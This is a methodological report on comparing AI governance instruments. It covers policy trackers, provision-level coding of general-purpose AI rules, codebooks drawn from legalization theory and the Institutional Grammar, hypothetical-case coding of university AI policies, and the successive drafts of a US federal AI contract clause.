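AGORA and the 2025 Index also differ in which individual laws they include. A statute that mentions artificial intelligence once in its preamble meets the Index's rule but not AGORA's, while a law on self-driving cars that never uses the phrase can enter AGORA but not the Index. A researcher therefore can't convert one count into the other by multiplying by a fixed factor.

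For American states, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counts one AI-related law in 2016, 49 by 2023 and 131 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills. Small changes in method can't explain growth this large, but "AI-related" can cover very different laws. One tracker of state legislation counts "core" AI laws separately. Its Colorado report, *State Spotlight*, lists more than 108 AI-related bills introduced since 2021 but only thirteen core AI laws signed. A headline could use either number, and the smaller one depends on somebody's judgment about which laws are core. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) uses a different boundary and discusses AI laws together with laws on data centers.

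Two international trackers list policies by country. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) maintains the AI Policy Navigator, which has 89 country profiles. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) publishes a Global AI Law and Policy Tracker. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes both as inventories that record which instruments exist and their status. They don't record which duties an instrument imposes, on whom, or with what legal force.

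| Tracker | Scope | Unit | Main information | Updates and method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA | Documents directly and substantively about AI, mostly American | A law or one AI-related part of it | Text, dates, status, summary, 77 tags | Monthly releases; public screening rules and codebook |
| OECD AI Policy Navigator | AI policy in 89 country profiles | An instrument | Existence and status | One of the trackers Arnold and colleagues criticized |
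| IAPP tracker | AI law and policy worldwide | An instrument | Existence and status | One of the trackers Arnold and colleagues criticized |
| AI Index, 2026 edition | Enacted laws in the G20 | A law | Number of laws | Annual; short public description of the search |
| Colorado report of the state tracker | State bills since 2021 | A bill or law | Bills introduced and "core" laws signed | Data through the first quarter of 2026 |

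In 2024, Arnold and colleagues wrote that existing trackers tended not to publish their inclusion criteria or explain how they found documents, and that many seemed poorly maintained. They were introducing a competing product, and the other trackers may have improved since. The complaint about criteria still matters because, without an inclusion rule, readers cannot tell whether a missing law was out of scope or overlooked.

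The trackers also draw on one another. AGORA's screeners look for candidates in the OECD and IAPP collections, and Schwab and colleagues began their search with the OECD's. A law's presence in all of these is weaker evidence of a thorough search than it seems, since a law missing from one collection is more likely to be missing from those that draw on it.

Trackers' totals also differ because they include documents with different legal statuses. The collection behind *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* has 1,260 policy instruments, a total similar to AGORA's. In an audit of 1,233 of them, 428 were in force, 792 were pending and 13 were dead. Nearly two thirds were proposals, which the AI Index would not count.

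A tracker's contents also depend on which documents are available. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) describes a collection of 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions, 45 of which have only one document. Four North American jurisdictions account for 95 of the documents and eleven African ones for 13. The researchers attribute this distribution to regulatory approaches and the availability of documents, and warn against reading it as a measure of regulatory activity.

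### Coding provisions in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues wanted to know what AI rules require, so they coded individual provisions. They studied twenty "AI middle powers," which they define as jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models but have some influence over how people use those models. The group includes France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya, Peru and the European Union, which they count as a jurisdiction of its own. They looked only for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task and that others can build into their own products.

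They searched for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents.

Every candidate instrument went through an eight-step scope test. Once the researcher has confirmed the jurisdiction, an instrument can qualify either by defining general-purpose AI or a recognized subclass such as generative AI, or by containing a provision, in one of the four areas, that responds to risks specific to general-purpose models. Losing control of an AI system always counts as such a risk, as does AI that helps people develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

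The instrument must also direct an identified actor to do something, unless it is a national strategy or similar planning document. In the final steps, researchers excluded expired and withdrawn texts, classified each remaining instrument's legal form and decided whether to include it. They referred uncertain cases to the team's lead and methodological supervisor, who resolved them by clarifying the rule.

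The test admitted 101 instruments. It excluded the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the only binding international treaty on the subject, because the convention addresses AI in general. The data therefore don't reflect that eight of the twenty jurisdictions had negotiated or signed it. South Africa has no instruments in the data. Its only candidate was a draft national policy, which the government withdrew in April 2026.

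Schwab and colleagues also leave out court rulings, defense and national security instruments, and most voluntary industry commitments. They exclude defense because governments often don't publish the relevant documents, so a researcher can't distinguish a secret rule from one that doesn't exist. Applying that exclusion to the United States would probably remove much of AGORA's material from Congress. Because the study excludes most voluntary commitments, it offers no evidence on companies' frontier safety frameworks.

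By default, the researchers created one record for each relevant section of an instrument. They copied its text, marked every governance area it addressed, and coded details such as who bears the duty and how strongly the text expresses it. A language model proposed codes for most records, and a researcher checked each one against the original. The 587 records consist of 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences.

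### When an absence counts as a finding

Before recording a confirmed absence, a researcher had to search official gazettes, statute databases, implementing decrees, and the websites of ministries and regulators responsible for AI. The search terms were the same for every jurisdiction, translated into the language of the source. An outside expert then had to review the report on that jurisdiction and find no other instrument. The team interviewed experts on Canada, Chile and Japan, and experts on the other seventeen jurisdictions checked the reports separately.

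If the team couldn't finish a search, it recorded "coverage uncertain" and investigated further. Schwab and colleagues still treat a confirmed absence as less certain than a provision, which anyone can read, because a better-funded search or one by a native speaker might find something the team missed.

Twenty jurisdictions and four areas make only 80 combinations, so the researchers must have recorded the 205 absences in smaller units, apparently while assessing individual instruments. A country with many instruments could therefore have more absences than a country with one. Incident reporting accounts for 78 of the absences, although only ten jurisdictions lack a reporting duty of their own. The study's coverage table is a better guide to the gaps. If one counts only domestic law for France and Germany, 20 of the 80 combinations are empty, and half of those are in incident reporting.

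AGORA records only the absence of topics from individual documents. Its annotators consider every tag for each document, so "FALSE" in a finished record means that somebody looked for the topic in that document and didn't find it. If AGORA contains no Kenyan law on a topic, users can't infer that Kenya has none, because nobody has promised to search Kenyan law completely.

### What a list of instruments hides

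Schwab and colleagues' figures for five jurisdictions show how little the number of instruments reveals about legal force:

| Jurisdiction | Instruments | Provisions | Provisions in binding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16 | 44 | 12 |
| India | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Japan | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 8 |
| Israel | 3 | 8 | 0 |

Counting instruments would make the United Kingdom look three times as active as South Korea. The United Kingdom also has more binding provisions, but all twelve of them come from the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none imposes a duty on providers of general-purpose models. South Korea's framework act and decree define which models they cover, set a threshold for the computing power used in training, and require assessment and evaluation.

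Of the 382 provisions in the sample, 85 (22 percent) are in binding law, and the European Union and Brazil account for 44 of those. The 382 include provisions from guidance, strategies and bills that no legislature has passed, so 22 percent is not the share of enacted rules that are binding. Chile and Nigeria are in the data only because of such bills, so a dataset limited to enacted law would omit them.

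Evaluation is the clearest example of what provision-level coding adds. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI in sixteen jurisdictions. A tag like AGORA's would correctly mark the subject as present in most of the sample. However, only six of the provisions are in binding law, and four of those six require someone to carry out an evaluation. Two of the four, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's framework act, apply to the company that built the model. The Korean article contradicts the abstract's claim that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer.

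Incident reporting has similar gaps. Under the study's definition, a complete reporting duty specifies a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 provisions on reporting, 19 state no consequence, and only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two of the three are in the EU's AI Act, one added by a later amendment, and the third is in a Brazilian resolution on the use of AI in courts. An inventory that lists "incident reporting" as a topic would not show these gaps.

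The researchers coded each instrument's legal form separately from the wording of its provisions, and the two often don't match. Most of the 94 provisions coded as "must" requirements are not in binding law, so a coder who inferred legal force from the verb would have wrongly counted many of them as binding.

### How the scope rule could have shaped the findings

A main conclusion of the study is that governments regulate how people use general-purpose AI far more than they regulate the models themselves. The scope test could have produced this pattern. Twelve instruments entered the data only because they define something like generative AI by what it produces, and such documents tend to be about using the tools. Schwab and colleagues therefore repeated their main analyses without those twelve instruments.

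The twelve borderline instruments contain 12 percent of the provisions, or about 46. The pattern became clearer without them, though the sample shifted somewhat toward rules about models because the excluded documents were disproportionately about deployment. They were also disproportionately non-binding, but even if none of their provisions had been binding, removing them would have raised the binding share only from 22 to about 25 percent, so most provisions would still lack legal force.

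Schwab and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem that the rerun can't address. They based their definition of general-purpose AI and their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, then used them to compare the EU with other jurisdictions. The EU's definitions match all six features of the study's definition, more than any other jurisdiction's, partly because the study's definition draws on the EU's. The researchers tried to limit this effect by setting a lower threshold for systemic risk than the EU does and by accepting definitions of narrower classes such as generative AI. A country that governs the same risks through concepts EU law doesn't use could still appear to have gaps.

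The definition of a serious incident creates gaps in the same way. It comes from the OECD and requires actual harm, so a duty to report a near miss doesn't count. In the data, a country with such a duty looks the same as a country with no reporting rules.

Schwab and colleagues add that their sample isn't representative of other countries and that the number of provisions measures how densely an instrument covers a subject, not how strict it is. The data also stop at 30 July 2026. AI-assisted translation of instruments in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean is another source of error. Each jurisdiction had one researcher, so some apparent differences between countries could be differences between coders.

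The team has published its lists of instruments, governing bodies and definitions, but shares the 587 provision records only on request. Readers can therefore check which documents passed the scope test, but would need the provision records to recalculate the 22 percent.

The paper also gives two counts of the jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas, sixteen in the abstract and fifteen in the conclusion. Germany could explain the difference, because it reaches three areas only if EU law counts. Taiwan could too, because it has an evaluation provision in the coverage table but none according to the text. Readers could at least check the entry for Taiwan in the public list of instruments, which records the areas each instrument addresses.

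## Turning a written commitment into codes

A topic code, such as AGORA's Evaluation tag, records what a provision is about. A codebook for comparing commitments also needs questions about their strength, such as who has to act, how firm the wording is, whether an outsider could detect a failure, and what would happen then. Two frameworks from political science supply such questions.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

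*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses three dimensions to describe how law-like an international arrangement is. Obligation means a rule legally binds an actor, so that others can judge the actor's conduct under legal procedures. Precision means the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means third parties, such as courts, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

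Each dimension is a matter of degree. The table abridges their indicators:

| Dimension | Strong | Intermediate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Unconditional duty that the parties meant to be legally binding | Escape clauses; below them, duties only to "endeavor" | Recommendations; an explicit statement that the text does not bind |
| Precision | Only narrow questions of interpretation | Broad areas of discretion | Nobody can determine whether conduct complies |
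| Delegation: disputes | Courts with binding decisions | Arbitration; below it, mediation | Political bargaining |
| Delegation: making and implementing rules | Binding regulations, centrally enforced | Coordination standards; monitoring and publicity | A forum for negotiations |

An arrangement can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an accord on European security, was moderately precise but explicitly non-binding. Abbott and colleagues sort arrangements into the eight possible combinations of high and low values. They rank these combinations, giving obligation the most weight and precision the least, but warn against treating the ranking as a strict order.

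The definition deliberately leaves out how demanding a rule is and whether anyone obeys it. A company's promise to do something trivial would rate highly on all three dimensions if it were binding, precise and independently enforced.

Abbott and colleagues concede that nobody can fully turn these dimensions into measurements. They criticize an earlier researcher for applying a four-point scale of "concreteness" without describing the points. A more precise rule also doesn't always restrain people more. Suppose drivers normally go 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less than usual. A "drive slowly" sign brings them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 changes nothing.

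The effect of vague wording also depends on who interprets it. The Sherman Act, an American antitrust statute, bans "conspiracies in restraint of trade," and courts have made that phrase more precise case by case. In most of international relations, courts are weak or absent, so those governed by a vague rule usually interpret it themselves. A company applying its own voluntary safety policy is in much the same position. A code for precision therefore means little unless the reader also knows who has final authority to interpret the text.

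### The Institutional Grammar

The other framework takes individual sentences apart. Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), proposed a syntax for the statements that tell people what to do. Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues (2010), in *A Systematic Approach to Institutional Analysis*, illustrate its five components with a traffic rule:

| Component | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
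| Attribute | The actor | You |
| Deontic | The modal verb that requires, permits or forbids | must |
| Aim | The action or goal | stop your car |
| Condition | When and where it applies | at a red light |
| Or else | The sanction | or a police officer will give you a ticket |

In this grammar, a statement with all five components is a "rule." A statement that lacks only the sanction is a "norm," and one that lacks both the sanction and the modal verb is a "strategy." These labels may surprise a lawyer, because a statutory requirement can be coded as a norm. Under a federal transportation statute, metropolitan planning organizations "shall coordinate plans" for a project that crosses their boundaries. Basurto and colleagues code this as a norm because the provision states no sanction.

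*The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a critique with a similar title, argues that the boundary between norms and rules is unclear because, outside routine behavior, one can always assume some "or else." For instance, a company that broke a safety promise might face bad press or resignations. If coders counted such guesses as sanctions, nearly every promise would have one, so a codebook should accept only consequences that the text states.

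Basurto and colleagues were the first to try coding legislation this way, using the transportation statute and a Georgia abortion law. They discarded titles, preambles and definitions, divided the text into sections and then sentences, and split any sentence that contained more than one statement. If a statement left out an actor or condition that an earlier provision made clear, coders could fill it in. If no condition appeared anywhere, they recorded that the statement applied at all times.

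Crawford and Ostrom treat "must" as more forceful than "should," but Basurto and colleagues simplified the coding by giving the two words equal force. Applying that rule to companies' AI policies would erase a difference that researchers often want to measure.

*Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020), a later revision of the grammar, divides the old "condition" into two components. An activation condition determines when a statement applies, and an execution constraint limits how the actor may carry out the action. In the codebook's example, organic farmers may sell their produce under the organic label on condition that they apply for certification. Applying for certification is the activation condition, and "under the organic label" is the execution constraint.

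They also turn the sanction into a full statement with its own actor and verb. For example, organic farmers must follow the regulations, or else certifiers must revoke their certification, or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifier's accreditation. Writing out the chain shows who enforces each duty and that the last step is optional, since its verb is "may."

Finally, Frantz and Siddiki code the definitions that Basurto and colleagues discarded. They call these statements "constitutive" because they create or describe something instead of telling anyone to act. One example is in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models. According to Schwab and colleagues, it defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model on which others can build) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A coder who skipped the definitions would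 miss the threshold that determines which models the law covers.

### Eight fields for three sentences

The full grammar takes more than a hundred pages to explain, and most comparisons of AI policies don't need that much detail. A small codebook can take its fields from both frameworks:

| Field | Decision rule | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer | Name whoever must act. Replace pronouns and look up group names. | Attribute |
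| Verb strength | *Firm*: must, shall, will, commit to. *Advisory*: should. *Effort*: aim, endeavor, work toward. *Permission*: may. If two apply, choose the weaker. | Deontic |
| Trigger | Record the event that activates the duty. If there is none, enter "always (default)." | Activation condition |
| Measurable threshold | Record a number, deadline or named test that an outsider could check. Otherwise enter "none." | Precision |
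| Exceptions | Copy any words that let the bearer do less. | Obligation |
| Who decides | Name whoever judges what the words require. If the text is silent, enter "bearer (default)." | Delegation |
| Who verifies | Name anyone other than the bearer whom the text tells to check performance. | Delegation |
| Consequence | Record only a stated result of failure, and who imposes it. | Or else |

Coders fill in each field from the sentence alone, then search the rest of the document and mark anything they find there as "elsewhere." This records both the reading of the sentence and the reading of the whole document, so coders don't have to choose between them. They mark a field "unclear" when the text supports two answers. The fields would also fit a contract clause, although the buyer and the supplier may each be a bearer.

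The first sentence to code is Anthropic's promise, in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to publish Risk Reports. The second is the California Legislature's instruction, in SB 53, to the state's Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services about what to weigh when they forward safety reports to other parts of government. The third, as quoted by Wang and colleagues, is the White House line on trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse and harm on a company's products.

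| Field | Anthropic | SB 53 | White House, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words coded | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | "shall strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security | "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" |
| Bearer | Anthropic | Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services | The companies that signed (elsewhere) |
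| Verb strength | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| Trigger | Always (default) | Forwarding a report | Always (default) |
| Measurable threshold | 3 to 6 months | None | None |
| Exceptions | None in the sentence; redactions (elsewhere) | None in the sentence | Unclear: "generally" |
| Who decides | Bearer (default) | Bearer (default) | Bearer (default) |
| Who verifies | Outside reviewer, about once a year (elsewhere) | Nobody in the sentence | Nobody |
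| Consequence | Internal corrective action (elsewhere) | Unclear: civil penalty (elsewhere) | None stated |

All three verbs are firm, but an outsider could check only Anthropic's promise. Rating company frameworks by their verbs alone would give "will publish" and "commit to empowering" the same score. The threshold field distinguishes them because "empowering" has no number, date or test.

"Shall strongly consider" shows another weakness in the verb field, because the duty is firm but requires only consideration. An official who carefully considered trade secrets and then forwarded the report unchanged would have complied. A larger codebook could add a field for whether the bearer must achieve a result, follow a procedure or only consider a matter.

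This sentence is also unrepresentative of SB 53 as a whole. The act's main reporting duty concerns "critical safety incidents" and has a 15-day deadline, so it would be coded as having a trigger and a threshold. Coders should avoid presenting the result for a single sentence as a description of the whole law.

### Where the rules leave doubt

Coders could put the phrase "as appropriate" in several fields. In another White House commitment, companies agree to work with industry peers and standards bodies "as appropriate" on a way to identify AI-generated audio and images. The phrase could describe how they will cooperate, or it could let a company decide that no cooperation is appropriate. Under the codebook above, coders record it as an exception, with the company as the default judge of what is appropriate.

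The transportation statute requires planning to be comprehensive "to the degree appropriate" and ties that degree to the complexity of the transportation problems. Basurto and colleagues coded all of this as part of the aim, whereas the eight-field codebook would treat it as an exception with a stated criterion. Either choice can work if every coder makes the same one. A useful rule is to record whether the text says what makes something appropriate, because critics can base an argument on a stated criterion.

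Definitions elsewhere cause more serious errors, as two law firms' summaries of SB 53 show. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says that "large frontier developers" must report critical safety incidents, while ZwillGen says that all frontier developers must. Coders relying on different summaries would therefore record different bearers of the duty. ZwillGen is probably right, since it separately lists a duty that applies only to large developers.

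The two summaries also give different triggers. Davis Wright Tremaine lists only incidents that involve actual harm, while ZwillGen includes model behavior that "materially risks" death or serious injury. A near miss could therefore count only under ZwillGen's description. Both firms were writing quick overviews for clients, so coders need to take the definition from the statute itself.

A commitment can change in meaning when its scope is rewritten, even if the rest of its wording stays the same. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* names seven companies, and nine more joined later. For the first seven, the commitments covered generative models more powerful than the industry frontier. When eight of the others signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. A company well behind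 the frontier could therefore release a model that fell under the second wording but not the first. It is unclear how either limit applies to a trust and safety team, which usually works on all of a company's products.

How to code an omission depends on the field. Frantz and Siddiki fill in a missing condition as "under all conditions," which makes the duty as broad as possible, but they leave a missing sanction blank. The White House line states no condition, so it gets the broadest possible trigger. Marking such entries as "default" lets a researcher distinguish them from text that explicitly says "at all times."

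Coders must also decide how many commitments a sentence contains. The White House line goes on to promise safety research, privacy, the protection of children and work to "proactively manage the risks of AI." Splitting the sentence by its grammar produces five statements. Wang and colleagues turned it into four yes-or-no indicators and left out the last promise, perhaps because it is so general that almost any safety work would satisfy it.

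### Coding by hypothetical case

Another approach is to take a concrete situation and determine how the written rules would classify it. Poudyal (2026) used this approach in *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* to compare 20 Australian universities' rules on students' use of generative AI. He wrote 15 short cases and applied each one to every university's public documents, which produced 300 classifications.

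Twelve cases combine four uses of AI with three kinds of disclosure. The student uses AI for an outline, for rewriting, for one paragraph or for a major first draft, and then discloses this, says nothing or makes a false declaration. The remaining cases cover sources that the student finds with AI and verifies, fabricated references, and an outline for an assignment that explicitly bans AI. Because the student's conduct in each case is the same at every university, any difference in the answers should come from the rules or from the coding.

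Each combination received one of five codes:

| Code | Meaning | Number out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly permitted | Direct and unconditional authorization | 0 |
| Permitted with conditions | Authorization subject to stated requirements | 27 |
| Potential policy breach | A relevant provision may apply, but its scope or effect is ambiguous | 97 |
| Clearly prohibited | A provision directly prohibits the conduct | 120 |
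| Indeterminate | The documents are insufficient or contradictory | 56 |

Many universities allow AI with the teacher's approval. Such a rule counts as conditional, so the zero in the first row doesn't mean that the universities ban AI.

"Indeterminate" lets coders record that the documents give no supportable answer. Poudyal keeps this separate from disagreement between universities, which he measures with normalized entropy:

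H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ) / ln(5)

Here pᵢ is the share of universities with code i. H is 0 if all universities have the same code and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five. For disclosed rewriting, the universities split into groups of eight, five, five and two, so the shares are 0.40, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10, and H is 0.80. For verified source discovery, H is only 0.38 because 16 of the 20 universities were coded indeterminate. Low entropy can therefore mean either that universities have similar rules or that most of them leave the question open.

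The method can find gaps that a field-by-field codebook would miss. At both Curtin University and RMIT University, the binding documents didn't mention generative AI in any of the 15 cases, and coders recorded educator discretion in 13. A "who decides" field would make the two universities look alike, but Curtin had one indeterminate case and RMIT had ten. Curtin's guidance requires students to have written permission, which settles what happens if a teacher has said nothing. RMIT's guidance refers students to their course requirements and provides no default if those don't address the question either.

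The agreement results are much less encouraging. A second person coded 75 of the 300 combinations without seeing the original classifications, and the two coders agreed on 43, or 57.3 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.395 (95 percent confidence interval 0.244 to 0.539), where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 88 percent, with a kappa of 0.824, on the narrower question of whether the student had met the disclosure requirements.

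In 11 of the 32 disagreements, the original code was "potential policy breach" and the second coder chose "clearly prohibited." In another ten, the original code was "indeterminate" and the second coder found conditional permission. Those ten are a large share of the indeterminate codes, since only about 14 of the 75 combinations would have been indeterminate if the sample matched the full dataset. The second coder might therefore have reported far fewer gaps in the universities' rules than the 56 in the table.

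Poudyal used an AI agent to help find evidence and draft the original codes, while the second coder worked without AI. The comparison can't show how much of the disagreement came from that difference and how much from ambiguous policies or an unclear codebook. Poudyal left the original dataset unchanged because correcting only a quarter of it would have mixed two standards. He kept both coders' labels so readers can inspect the disputed cases.

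The same method would work for AI companies' commitments. Most coders would call an eight-month gap between Anthropic's Risk Reports a breach, but they may well disagree about a two-month gap or a heavily redacted report. For the White House line, a case might describe a company that halves its trust and safety staff but gives the team power to block product launches. It's unclear from the text whether that team is more or less "empowered," so "indeterminate" seems the right code.

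Results depend heavily on which cases the researcher writes. Every university was clear about an explicit ban and most were unclear about source discovery, so adding more cases of either kind would change the overall share of indeterminate answers even if the policies stayed the same. Comparing universities on a single case is more informative than the overall share.

### What happens to legal meaning

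Lawyers may object that a provision means more than its coded fields record. For example, Abbott and colleagues describe how the founding treaty of the European Economic Community prohibits agreements that fix prices and, more generally, agreements that distort competition. A coder would record one precise ban and one vague ban. The drafters included the vague ban because they couldn't anticipate every harmful agreement, and they gave a court authority to apply it. Recording the bans in separate rows omits that the vague one was meant to cover whatever the precise one missed.

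Negotiators also often choose vague wording deliberately, so a coder who treats it as poor drafting would misunderstand the text.

Coders can reply that they should record vague text as vague. They can report that the White House line has no measurable threshold without deciding what "empowering" means. This reply is convincing for company promises, because Wang and colleagues found that the commitments, as written, gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, and no court would supply them. A coder who chose a sensible meaning for "empowering" would be adding a promise that the companies never made.

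The reply is weaker for statutes, because courts and agencies can give vague words a definite meaning over time. Entering "none" in the threshold field for the Sherman Act would fit the statute's text but misrepresent American antitrust law. Coders can reduce the problem by naming the court or agency under "who decides" and linking provisions that work together, but they would still have to read the case law to learn what the words now require.

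Recording vagueness also takes judgment, and Poudyal's two coders often differed over whether a rule was ambiguous or clear. Coders should disagree less if they check whether a sentence contains a number, a deadline or a named test than if they judge whether it is precise. This check would miss wording that is precise without any of the three, such as an unconditional ban on a specific act.

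## Coding procurement terms and contracts

A company can change its safety policy on its own, but it normally needs the customer's consent to change a contract, and the customer can claim a remedy if the company breaches it. Someone coding a contract therefore has to find out who signed it, which documents make up the agreement, and which document prevails if two conflict.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for US federal agencies, spent much of 2026 writing a standard contract clause for AI. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), is only nine pages but raises most of the problems that contracts pose for coders.

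### Who owes what, and under which documents

The draft puts most duties on the "Contractor," the firm that signs with the government. If that firm is a reseller, the company that built the model is a "Service Provider," which the draft defines as not being a party to the contract. Many provisions begin "The Contractor and Service Provider must." Copying both names into the bearer field would assign a duty to a company that may not have agreed to it. The draft makes the contractor responsible for the provider's adherence, so the contractor is the bearer. The codebook needs another field for the company whose conduct the provision concerns.

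Verbs can also mislead coders. Under one provision, the contractor "must have" a limited license to use government data for the work. The provision grants a permission, but a coder who relied on the verb would record a firm duty.

The draft also depends on other documents. It takes its definitions of data, AI and security incidents from statutes, and it requires the contractor, on request, to make commercial efforts to ensure that the system implements any AI directives the White House budget office issues during the contract. That duty can change without a contract amendment, so coders should record both the date of the contract and the date they read the incorporated documents.

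The clause overrides the supplier's own policies and commercial terms where they conflict. But for security incidents, the procedures of FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services, override the contract. Coders therefore have to record which document takes precedence on each topic.

The "consequence" field also means something different here. The draft bans suppliers from training models on government data but sets no penalty for doing so. In a company policy, "none stated" would often mean that breaking the commitment has no enforceable consequence. Under a contract, a government buyer can still use the general remedies for breach, which are in other clauses and in the law.

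Confidentiality limits what outsiders can learn about performance. The government generally can't disclose the confidential documents that a contractor submits to show compliance, and it doesn't have to reveal its own test data and methods. A researcher can therefore code the right to test without learning whether an agency used it.

### Five layers of text

American federal purchasing involves several layers of documents, and a supplier's duty can appear, change or disappear at each of them:

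| Layer | Example | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Government-wide rule | Executive order of July 2025; budget office memoranda of April and December 2025 | Agencies |
| Standard clause | GSA's clause 552.239-7001 | Nobody, until a contract includes it |
| Solicitation | An update to GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of standing contracts | Firms that want to sell through the schedule |
| Signed contract and orders | An agency's order for a chatbot | The parties |
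| Supplier's usage terms | A developer's acceptable use policy | The customer, unless a higher layer overrides them |

The Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the office's December 2025 guidance as imposing documentation and disclosure obligations on AI contractors. The guidance also directed agencies to revise their procurement policies, which is how such obligations get into contracts. Coders should therefore record the agency as the bearer of the obligation when they code a memorandum, and the supplier only when they code a contract.

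GSA adopted its final clause as a "class deviation," a departure from its regular acquisition regulation that it can use before formal rulemaking. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contracting officers could add the clause to new contracts immediately and could also modify existing ones. For schedule contracts, GSA sends every holder the same modification. When GSA planned to do this with the first draft of the clause, Bradley (2026) warned that holders would have 60 days to accept it or risk losing their contracts.

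The parties can also remove terms. Under the March draft, they could revise four paragraphs when placing an order: intellectual property and data (which contains the ban on training), privacy, data portability, and model changes. A dataset based only on the standard clause would show the ban as covering every purchase, even if some orders had waived it. The revisable paragraphs did not include the government's testing rights.

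A contract can include a clause that doesn't apply to it. The law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), calls the final version "self-deleting" in some situations, for example when only the contractor's internal systems use a language model. Searching contracts for the clause number would therefore overcount the purchases it governs. Where the clause applies, it generally takes precedence over the supplier's conflicting policies, including "click-wrap" terms, which a user accepts by clicking a button.

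### One clause in three versions

Coders need a rule even for dating this clause, because it has several possible dates. The first draft is dated February 2026, but Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) reports that GSA released it on 6 March. GSA announced the second draft on 17 June in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), set a comment deadline of 3 August, while Crowell & Moring's alert gives both 3 August and 1 August. GSA released the final text on 28 September, made it mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and planned to add it to the schedule on 6 November. For any one contract, the relevant date is when the parties signed or modified it.

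The table compares the coded provisions of the first draft with later wording. Each entry in the last column gives the version it comes from, because GSA may have changed a June provision again before September.

| Question | March draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Data use: what happens to government data when the contract ends? | Supplier deletes it, along with custom models and all copies, and certifies this | Final: same duty, now naming fine-tuned model weights and caches |
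| Testing: can the government run its own tests on the live system? | Yes; supplier must provide the tools | Final: yes; supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools |
| Permitted uses | Any lawful government purpose | June: only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
| Audit: what must the supplier hand over on request? | Existing documents sufficient to show compliance | June: source code, model weights and trade secrets exempt |
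| Suspension | Until the supplier resolves performance issues | Final: at any time |
| Termination: what does the supplier owe? | Reasonable decommissioning costs, in some cases | Final: at most 25 percent of the affected order |

The final entries on deletion and testing come from *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), which advises private buyers to copy parts of the clause. A yes-or-no question about testing rights would show no change between the versions, even though the supplier's duty to provide tools became weaker. The deletion duty may have changed less than it seems. The March draft already covered fine-tuned models and derivatives of government data, so the final version may only be more explicit.

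The government gained power over suspension, since it no longer needs an unresolved performance issue to suspend. It lost some power over termination, because a supplier now owes at most $1 million in decommissioning costs if an agency cancels a $4 million order for cause. Combining these changes into a single "strictness" score would require weighing them against each other.

An audit usually means that the buyer or an independent reviewer inspects the supplier's records, and none of the entries in the audit row fits that definition. The codebook should use separate codes for documents provided on request, tests by the buyer, and inspections.

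The final version also contains some awkward wording. The March draft listed "unbiased AI principles," which required truthfulness and political neutrality. GSA later cut the list, but *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to those principles on request. A coder has to look for the principles' meaning in the executive order or mark the term as undefined. Another passage is worded so that the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty" where information is incomplete. The March draft applied that duty to the AI system, which is surely still the intention.

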